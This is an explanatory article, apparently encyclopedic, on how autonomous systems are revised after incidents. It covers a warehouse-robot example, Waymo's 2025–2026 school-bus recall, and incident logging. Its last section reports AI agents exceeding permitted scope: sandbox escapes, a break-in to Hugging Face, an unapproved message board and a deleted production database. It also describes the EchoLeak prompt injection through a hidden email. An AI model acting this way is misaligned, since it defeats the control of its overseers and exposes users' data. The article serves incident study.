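# How autonomous systems are revised after operational incidents

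## Incidents, behaviour specifications and the loop between them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, warehouse robots, delivery drones and software agents (programs that use a language model to browse the web, write code or place orders on someone's behalf). When one of these systems misbehaves in service, its makers and operators can use the record of the incident to change the rules, limits or training behind the behaviour, and then deploy the revised version. Aviation and healthcare have learned from accidents in a similar way for decades, but a single software update can change every vehicle in a fleet, or every copy of an agent, within days.

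*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) counts people as part of an autonomous system, alongside the software and the machines. It attributes the vast majority of failures to mistakes by the people and organisations around the technology. The paper gives no figures for that claim, but it is still a useful warning, because the cause of an incident may be a maintenance schedule or a staffing decision that a new software version does not change.

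An incident is a recorded event in operation in which the system caused harm, risked harm or broke a rule it should have followed. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's vehicles did in 2025 and 2026, has had an incident even if no child was near the road. The OECD uses the word more narrowly. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and places near misses under "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The narrower definition suits an organisation that wants to count harms across countries. The wider one works better for repair, because a near miss can expose the same fault as a collision before anyone is hurt.

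### What a behaviour specification looks like

A behaviour specification is anything that states or fixes how the system should act. The international standard for software vocabulary, which Abeywickrama and colleagues cite, has a stricter definition, a detailed formulation that definitively describes the system. Few deployed systems have a single document like that. The specification is usually spread across several forms, and incident investigators have to know which of them governed the behaviour.

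The simplest behaviour specification is an explicit rule, such as a speed limit. Engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy scored each trip by how badly it violated each rule, with zero for full compliance. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that must briefly exceed a 45 km/h limit. Under a pass-or-fail rule, the car has already failed, so nothing in the rule discourages it from staying above 45 km/h. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the car slows down again as soon as it can.

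Rules can conflict, so a specification also needs an order of priority. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car must either hit an obstacle or cross a double solid line, and it crosses the line because the rule against collisions ranks higher. Choosing an order is harder than this example suggests. The 19 rules in *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, allow more than 10<sup>35</sup> possible orders, and different traffic situations call for different ones.

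A cost function instead handles conflict by combining several scores into one number, often a weighted sum, and the software picks the action with the lowest total. If someone has set the weights carelessly, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a collision, which cannot happen under a strict ranking. Censi and colleagues permit sums only among rules of equal rank.

Engineers can also reduce the range of situations the rules have to cover by limiting the system's operating domain, which is the set of places, times and conditions in which it is allowed to run. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that most driving systems depend on a carefully defined domain. Traffic law alone is too imprecise for a machine. Under the UK Highway Code, for instance, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in, but they have to judge the distance themselves.

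OpenAI publishes a long document on how its language models should behave, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how that document is structured. Each instruction has a level of authority that depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer who builds on the model or a user. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, but they can change defaults such as tone.

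Training data can also serve as a specification, and sometimes it is the only one. A system that reads X-rays may be required only to match expert radiologists' readings of the same images. If those readings were wrong, the system can err while meeting its target, and an investigator will find no faulty wording to correct.

### Three faults behind one collision

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries bins along aisles where people also walk. Its owner wants it to stop at least one metre short of anyone in its way. The robot needs two metres to stop on dry concrete, so the engineers wrote a rule that it must brake fully from three metres away when travelling forward. One day, the robot hits a worker's leg.

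Perhaps a software delay kept the robot from braking until it was a metre and a half from her. In that case, the specification was sound and the robot failed to meet it, so the engineers should remove the delay and keep the specification as it is. Specifying a longer braking distance might prevent the next collision, but it would also hide the delay.

Suppose instead that the robot was reversing out of a bay. The rule covers only forward travel, so the robot followed it and still hit someone. The brakes were not faulty. The specification was incomplete, and the remedy is to add a clause for reversing.

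Suppose instead that the robot was moving forward, braked at exactly three metres, and slid. The roof had leaked overnight, and the wet floor halved the wheels' grip, which doubled the stopping distance to four metres. The engineers had assumed dry concrete, probably without writing it down. Two revisions would work. The owner can make the assumption true again by mending the roof and keeping robots out of wet aisles, which narrows the operating domain. Or the engineers can stop relying on a dry floor and have the robots brake from five metres.

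*The meaning of requirements*, by the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), distinguishes requirements from specifications, which explains the wet floor case. A requirement is a condition on the world, such as "the robot hits nobody". A specification is a restricted version of the requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to include facts about those surroundings. If one of those facts is wrong, the machine can meet its specification while the requirement fails.

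Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by assuming nothing. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose specification forbids it to hit a wall. A tool that builds the control program automatically allows for the worst case, in which walls move and strike the robot, and reports that no program can comply. The tool needs the added assumption that walls do not move. People supply such assumptions from common sense, so they seldom notice them until one fails.

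On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw airport and two people died. Pilots were on board, but the braking logic used its own test for whether the aircraft had landed. The aircraft touched down so lightly that its left landing gear did not compress far enough to pass the test. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* puts the resulting delay in the spoilers and thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft, at about nine seconds. The crew had also come in faster than usual after a windshear warning, so the test does not account for the whole accident. Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, later analysed the crew manual's description of the braking system and found ambiguities and omissions there too.

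The boundary between an incomplete rule and a false assumption is partly a matter of choice. Someone could call the warehouse rule incomplete because it lacks a clause for wet floors. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, face the same difficulty with their scheme, which sorts causes into the system's design, its context and the agent's errors of understanding or decision. They advise putting a cause in whichever category best helps to identify a remedy. For example, if malicious text on a web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the agent's developer can improve how its inputs are filtered, and somebody else can block the page.

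Language models often depart from their written specifications. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking, itself one of the models under test, as the grader. GPT-4o complied with the specification in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday prompts and did not weight them by importance or by how often such requests occur, so the results are not failure rates in service. OpenAI had also trained the older models before it wrote parts of the current specification. The results do show that a model's conduct can differ from the written rule, so an investigator has to check both.

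### From record to release

The work after an incident has seven steps. In the table, "operator" covers both the company that runs the robots and the company that built them.

| Step | After the warehouse collision | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The robot saves its speed, position and sensor data; a manager writes up the injury | System and operator |
| Diagnose | Engineers replay the data and look for a breach, a gap in the rule or a false assumption | Operator, sometimes an outside investigator |
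| Limit harm | The robot halts; the manager closes the aisle | System at once, operator soon after; a regulator may order a stop |
| Revise | Engineers change the software, the rule or the operating domain | Operator |
| Test | They rerun the collision together with ordinary trips | Operator; a regulator may ask for the evidence |
| Release | One robot receives the update, then the rest | Operator, in some fields with a regulator's permission |
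| Watch again | The robots log every braking; staff look for repeats and for new trouble | System and operator |

In practice, the order is looser. Operators often cannot wait for a diagnosis before limiting harm, so they restrict the system, return it to the previous version or pause it as an interim measure. In *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems*, Vogel and Langendörfer (2025) propose a fast layer that detects risks and switches countermeasures on and off in near real time, and a slower layer that evaluates those decisions and changes policy. They argue that existing frameworks treat adaptation mostly as a review after the event. The distinction between immediate countermeasures and policy changes also applies to the warehouse, where a robot that halts after a collision protects one worker but will use the same braking rule on its next trip.

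Regulators influence revisions through what they can demand or forbid, which varies by industry. They seldom write the revisions themselves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats what happens after a report as a separate design choice, alongside who files the report and who receives it. For cars in the United States, the formal route is the safety recall, in which a manufacturer declares a defect and its remedy. Manufacturers often remedy software defects with a remote update.

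### Correcting the action or questioning the rule

Chris Argyris, who studied organisations at Harvard, supplied the standard terms for two depths of correction. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982, first printed in 1977), he defines learning as finding and correcting errors. In his example, a thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heat on when the room cools, which corrects the temperature but leaves the setting unexamined. Argyris called this single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would ask whether 68 degrees is the right setting.

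In the warehouse, removing the software delay is single-loop learning. Asking whether the braking rule should cover reversing or wet floors is double-loop learning, and investigators can use the same inquiry to ask whether robots and people should share an aisle at all.

Argyris thought that most organisations suppress the deeper inquiry, often without realising it. Their control systems exist to keep work within policy, and people find it much harder to raise an error when correcting it would question the policy or get somebody into trouble. He describes a newspaper whose senior managers competed destructively and insisted that a tighter financial information system would help. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained, hidden within the new system. His evidence comes from human organisations of the 1970s, so applying it to robots and software agents is an analogy,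 though a close one, because people still decide what to repair. If investigators blame the three-metre rule rather than a software delay, they implicate whoever approved the rule as well as creating work for an engineer.

He also points out that senior managers need figures they can compare across sites, and that such figures leave out the details of each event. Managers cannot tell from a monthly count of collisions whether a reversing robot or a wet floor caused them.

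OpenAI says that when training has taught a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, it treats the conflict as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is the double-loop option, but it is not necessarily better, because a company can lower its standard to match what the model already does. Publishing the Spec offers some protection against this, since anyone can compare the old text with the new.

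### When the repair brings a new failure

Every revision changes a system that people already rely on. The robots that now brake from five metres, for example, no longer slide into anyone on a wet floor. But in a busy aisle somebody is nearly always within five metres, so the robots stop, queue and block the way. Workers begin to squeeze between them and are injured in an aisle that had been safe for years. Engineers call this a regression, meaning a case that the system handled correctly before an update and handles wrongly after it.

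Adding an explicit rule can cause regressions, depending on its priority. Censi and colleagues call this "a potentially destructive operation" because, in general, the existing order among outcomes is preserved only if the new rule ranks below all the others. After an injury, however, people tend to want the new rule near the top.

Learned systems and written instructions give less warning of a change's side effects. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several training changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may together have tipped the model towards flattery. In May 2025 somebody altered the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to direct its answer on one political topic, and Grok began to raise alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.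 Both cases show that a change can affect behaviour far beyond its target, but Ezell and colleagues do not present either update as a repair after an incident, so the cases do not show how often repairs have such effects.

Before releasing a new version, an operator would ideally list every situation that it handles differently from the old one. Abeywickrama and colleagues found in 2022 that researchers had worked extensively on analysing, repairing and simulating specifications, but had done little to compare successive versions or work out how the differences would affect the system.

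## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released driving software that handled stopped school buses worse than earlier versions had. Under Texas law, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus) is out, and wait until the bus moves off. After the release, some Waymo cars stopped for these buses but then drove past while the arm was still out. Waymo found a cause and updated every affected car within eight weeks of the first event it knew of. A year later, federal regulators were asking why the violations had continued.

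### Two rules in the wrong order

Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The driving software already had a feature that kept the robotaxi from impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. The 20 August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, it could wrongly judge that a robotaxi waiting at a stopped school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. When that happened, the feature moved the robotaxi forward to clear the way.

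The car therefore had to stay still while the bus had its signals on and also keep out of the bus's way. When these rules conflicted, the software prioritized keeping out of the way. That priority was probably wrong before August too, but it did little harm as long as the software seldom mistook a waiting car for an obstacle.

The updated software reversed the order of the two rules, so that staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Both rules remain in force, as they would if an engineer swapped two entries in one of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks. Correcting the predictions would also have addressed the fault, but the new order protects children even when a prediction is wrong. However, the rule to stay still applies only if the car recognises that the bus's signals are on.

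Waymo did not disclose whether the old priority was a written rule, a weight in a cost function or something learned in training. The update also contained other "enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any later improvement came from the new priority.

### From the first event to the recall

The recall report gives this chronology for 2025:

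| Date | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release; it reaches the fleet broadly in mid-September | Original change |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is back in; Waymo's field monitoring picks up the event | Record |
| October | Engineers study a rise in the rate of such events, identify the behaviour and write a fix | Diagnose, revise |
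| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send the fix as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule, and starts an analysis of the risk | Decide on release |
| 5 to 17 November | After validating the hotfix, Waymo installs it on all affected vehicles in stages | Test, release |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board reviews the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses, and decides on a recall | Formal recall |
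| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 vehicles | Formal recall |

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions. The declared remedy in the December recall was the update the cars had already received by 17 November, so the recall did not change them further. News reports of violations "after the update" and "after the recall" therefore refer to the same fix.

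The chronology lists no interim measures. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the cars kept driving during school hours until they received the hotfix.

It also leaves out the outside pressure on Waymo. NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. The agency's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a car that came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

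The Atlanta event happened on 22 September, the same day as the first event in Waymo's chronology, but the two descriptions differ and neither filing connects them. Waymo also gave a different explanation for Atlanta. It said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025). If so, the car may have failed to detect the signals, which is a different fault from ranking two rules wrongly.

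The Atlanta event also led the Austin school district in Texas to check the cameras on its buses. The district's bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo cars, an assistant chief of its police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed 12 violations by October. On 29 October, the day before Waymo decided on the hotfix, the district wrote to the company to demand immediate action and $2,100 in unpaid fines.

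Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates". By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) called it alarming that five of them came after Waymo's letter. But those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo wrote the letter on the first day of a rollout that took until 17 November. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The letter was premature, since the district could reasonably have taken it to mean the problem was over.

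Within days, the head of NHTSA's defects office followed up by email, asking Waymo whether it had stopped service during school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall.

### Incidents before the August release

Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's records make it hard to attribute every incident to that release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* reports six incidents with the city's school buses since May 2025, the latest on 11 November. The newspaper does not date each one, but a count starting in May implies that at least one happened about three months before the release.

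Austin's records are less clear on this point. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* places the 19 violations the district recorded between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Most of the fleet did not have the new software until mid-September. However, the August date may only mark the start of the period the district searched.

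The videos also show more than one kind of behaviour. In at least three of the Atlanta incidents, a car crossed a double yellow line to get around the bus. Some of the Austin cars did not stop at all, according to NewsNation, and others passed the bus's first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed its second. The recall covers cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then set off again, which does not describe a car that never began to stop.

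By 14 November the two districts had recorded a total of 25 violations, while Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. The company and the districts may count differently, so the fault may also have caused the other 13. Waymo has not published an explanation for them.

Waymo said its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars had been doing so before. Most likely, Waymo's cars occasionally passed stopped buses for reasons the company has not disclosed, and the August release added a new and more frequent cause. In that case, the hotfix could have worked as intended and still left the older causes in place.

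In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks how the school bus problem got through validation if it was new, and why Waymo did not know about it or had not dealt with it before the public complaints if it was old. Both questions apply if there were both old and new causes. Koopman adds that a new fault would weaken safety claims based on the millions of miles Waymo had already driven, because the cars drove those miles with different software.

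### What happened after the update

The earliest publicly reported violation after 17 November took place in Austin on 1 December. The district's police chief, quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*, said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed, while students were boarding. His statement does not establish the cause, since the car may have waited for most of that minute and then set off, which would resemble the recalled fault, or may have just arrived and kept going, which would not.

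Early in December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was by then looking at how its cars recognise a bus's signals, which the new priority does not improve.

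On 19 December another car slowed for a bus but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to a video described in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24.

That month the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation, HWY26FH007. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations but, unlike NHTSA, cannot regulate. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs an event in Austin on 12 January in unusual detail.

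At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

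On these facts, the recalled fault did not cause this violation. The car stopped and stayed stopped until an agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The new priority could not have prevented the violation, because it applies only when the signals are on, and the car had just been told they were not.

A software update to the car would not correct the agent's mistake either, although it could make such a mistake less consequential. Waymo could prevent a car from proceeding on one agent's answer while the car's sensors still detect an extended stop arm. It could also give agents a clearer view or ask a second agent to confirm. The appropriate repair depends on what the agent could see, why the car needed to ask, and what its sensors had detected, none of which the NTSB has published.

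NHTSA had raised the same subject almost six weeks earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the company changes the interface its agents use.

On 14 January a Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route, and on 25 March another passed a bus while children were boarding. The NTSB added the March event to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). Both events are hard to classify because there is no public account of whether the car stopped first or contacted an agent. Of the five post-update events with a known date, one had a different immediate cause from the recalled fault, and the other four remain unexplained.

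The Austin figures suggest that the cars improved. The district counted 19 violations in the roughly 13 weeks before 20 November and five in the next eight weeks, a fall from about 1.5 a week to about 0.6. The later period includes the winter holiday, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The numbers are consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but are too small to show which part of the update helped.

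### The request to stop at school hours

In its letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company had made deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have temporarily narrowed the cars' operating domain, in the sense used for the warehouse robot.

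Waymo refused, saying its updates had already made a meaningful difference, and repeated its refusal when it announced the recall (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district asked again in January.

Koopman points out that, short of suspending service, Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used online school bus trackers to steer the cars away from buses. As far as he knows, it did neither. He also argues that a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence, and proposes a points system that would force a company to suspend operations after repeated dangerous driving. His complaint that Waymo has "two failed fixes" is less well supported, since the recall report describes only one update.

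Waymo based its case for continuing partly on the circumstances of each event, saying that its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". A video from Austin's South First Street shows why this did not reassure the district. The car waited while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road. The car's path may well have been clear, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child near a bus can turn back or run.

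Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. Its chief safety officer said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, and that he was confident they did so better than people. Human drivers set a low standard, and five of them passed the bus on East Oltorf Street on 12 January. The company often adds that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, but that figure covers all driving and does not measure performance around school buses.

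Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its buses since August by the time it had recorded 19 Waymo violations, so Waymo's share was about one in 350. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin, a figure Waymo has not published. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not include them.

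Commenting on Koopman's article, a reader who supported the NTSB investigation objected that a car with fewer deaths and injuries overall might be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. That is a reasonable argument for keeping robotaxis in general, but it is weaker against the district's request, which would have removed the cars only for about eight hours on school days.

### The federal query of November 2026

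On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened RQ26006, a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The notice, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, states that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025, but the agency has not found that the remedy failed.

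The majority is surprising because the school districts' figures show more violations before the remedy date than after it. Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 before that date. Austin's public record contains at least six after it, and Atlanta's total had risen to nine by January (Education Week, 2026), an increase of at most three. NHTSA must therefore be counting incidents that these districts did not report, or leaving out some that they did. In its December request, the agency asked Waymo for every allegation it knew of from the previous three years, including Waymo's internal field reports, whether or not anyone had issued a citation. NHTSA's total may well include events from Waymo's own monitoring and from other cities.

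Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on a full reading of the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether most of the incidents came after the fix.

The incidents may have become less frequent after the fix even if most of them happened after it. Waymo finished replacing the August release after only about two months of wide use, and the period since then covers almost a year. To compare the two periods, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. It asked Waymo for that number in December 2025, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published it.

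Waymo responded to the query by saying that it has "made significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Nothing in the public reports contradicts this. But the period includes the summer holiday, and how many weeks without a citation would be enough to show an improvement depends on how frequent the violations were before. Citations also undercount incidents because they depend on somebody recording the car. By Waymo's own account, the first event caused by the August release did not lead to a citation.

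The query was still open on 20 November 2026, when Waymo announced separate recalls over closed freeway lanes and hand signals at intersections, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The NTSB released its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026. When the NTSB opened its investigation, CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

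## Recording incidents and finding their causes

Robotaxis and software agents log everything they do, and nearly all of it is ordinary operation, so a person or program has to find the few minutes that went wrong. Different methods find different incidents. Waymo's own monitoring detected a car that drove past a school bus in September 2025, and cameras on Austin's school buses caught other cases that the bus drivers had not reported.

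### How an event gets noticed

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the running system and flags behaviour that breaks a stated condition. In the warehouse, the condition might be that no robot moves while a person is within a metre of it. The monitor catches breaches that people missed, but it checks only the conditions they thought to write down. If it relies on the robot's own sensors, it also misses any worker they fail to detect.

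Operators also set thresholds on sensor readings to detect events such as a jolt or sudden braking. These thresholds catch most collisions, whatever the cause, but miss errors that involve no abrupt motion, such as a car rolling past a school bus at 5 mph.

In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella describe a monitor for detecting unfamiliar driving conditions. A neural network learns to reproduce camera images from ordinary driving. It reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the car has met something outside the training data. Engineers decide how large an error should raise an alarm based on how many false alarms they will accept. Stocco and Tonella argue that a safety-critical monitor has to catch nearly every dangerous case, and that monitors of this kind can do so only by raising many false alarms.

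Suppose the warehouse robots make 100,000 trips a month and something goes wrong on 100 of them. With invented but plausible detection rates, the choice of threshold looks like this:

| Alarm threshold | Incidents caught | Incidents missed | False alarms | Staff time at 5 minutes per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 841 hours |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 999 | 91 hours |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 | 13 hours |

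The medium setting wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary trips, but these trips outnumber incidents so heavily that it still produces 11 false alarms for every real one. At the low setting, only about one alarm in a hundred is a real incident, so staff may stop looking carefully. The high setting saves staff time but leaves 40 incidents unrecorded, so nobody can learn from them.

Stocco and Tonella tried to ease this trade-off by retraining the monitor on its own false alarms. For example, if it raised an alarm while the car was keeping to its lane in their driving simulator, they treated the alarm as probably false and added those images to the monitor's examples of normal conditions. They report far fewer false alarms with no loss of detection, although this was a preliminary study in one simulator. The method also assumes that conditions are safe if the car has driven well so far, but sometimes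 the car has driven well in unsafe conditions by luck.

People notice problems that no automatic recording condition covers. When a safety driver takes the wheel, or a user stops an agent halfway through a task, the log shows that a person thought something was wrong. Some of these interventions are unnecessary, so engineers often simulate what the system would have done without them. Inattentive supervisors also miss mistakes, and an operator that removes its safety drivers loses most of these reports.

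Because complaints and outside cameras do not rely on the system's own sensors, they can reveal events that the system misread, but someone has to be there and report the event. In October 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, based on two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks and two crash reports that a federal order had required Cruise to file. The public reports helped lead the regulator to much more evidence. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise then identified 2,759 reports about how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one.

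### What the record has to contain

A software delay, a rule that covered only forward travel, or a wet floor could have caused the warehouse collision, and all three would produce the same entry in an injury book. To tell them apart, investigators need the software version, the sensor data, the robot's estimates of the worker's position and its own speed, the action it planned, and the action it carried out. If the robot planned to brake at three metres but braked at one and a half, there was a delay. If it never planned to brake, the estimates show whether it failed to detect the worker or detected her but found no rule that applied. The record also has to include human interventions. If the record of the January 2026 school bus event in Austin left out the remote agent's wrong answer, the car would appear to have made the decision itself.

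For software agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping every input and output, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any web page or email the agent read. Investigators also need to know which tools the agent had, what it asked each one to do, what each one returned, and which accounts and permissions the agent was using. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the effects on the computer's operating system and any delegation to other agents. It warns that raw interface events are hard to interpret. For example, a log might record a click on some region of a page when the investigator needs to know that the agent placed an order. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that when one agent continues another's work, their logs may have to be combined.

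In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those are different faults, and an outsider who cannot tell which one occurred cannot judge the repair. The model's written reasoning might show which one occurred, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

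Companies also delete logs for two good reasons, privacy and cost. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers could arrange to have nothing stored. The researchers suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can spend money or reach sensitive accounts. Thirty days can be too short. In 2026 OpenAI took 54 days to detect that one of its agents had reached an Australian government statistics portal during an evaluation.

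### An audit of 22 agent incidents

That delay appears in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), a single-author preprint that audits public reports of agents exceeding their permitted scope. Bouke looked for events made public between January 2025 and 26 September 2026 in which a language-model agent, acting through tools, had an effect outside that scope or tried to. He required a primary source, such as a report from the developer, an evaluator or a regulator, and stopped searching when two consecutive rounds of queries found nothing new. The search identified 22 incidents.

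Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations and six in internal tests. Three began in training or evaluation environments and reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a company's production database, happened in deployment. Developers watch their own tests closely and several chose to publish what they found, while a business whose agent misbehaves may have neither the logs nor any wish to publicise the event. The counts therefore don't show that agents behave better once deployed.

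Nine of the 22 reports do not record whether the agent could have completed its task within its permitted scope. In another six, it could not have. An impossible task needs to be corrected, or the agent needs a way to give up, whereas an agent that ignores a permitted route probably needs different training or instructions. The count of nine is approximate because a second reader, who had not seen the first reader's answers, agreed on this question for only 55% of the incidents. Most disagreements arose because one reader inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

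OpenAI's data suggest that impossible tasks matter. The evaluation that led its agents to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents set up an unapproved message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700). However, the agents may have spent longer on the unsolved tasks and so had more chances to use the board, and OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts.

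Many reports also leave out whether the agent tried to stop. In one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a command to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error. The model then tried to give up seven more times. If the log recorded only the final outcome, engineers might conclude that the model had refused to stop and retrain it instead of fixing the command.

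Failed attempts are missing for a similar reason, since companies usually write a report only after an attempt succeeds. Bouke treats the chance of an escape at each attempt as *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that its environment lets it succeed. In one study he cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so *b* was about 0.5. Developers can lower *a* through training and *b* by closing network connections, but they need a record of blocked attempts to know which is the larger problem. In 19 of the 22 incidents, a supposedly isolated environment had an open connection to the outside.

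### Replaying the event

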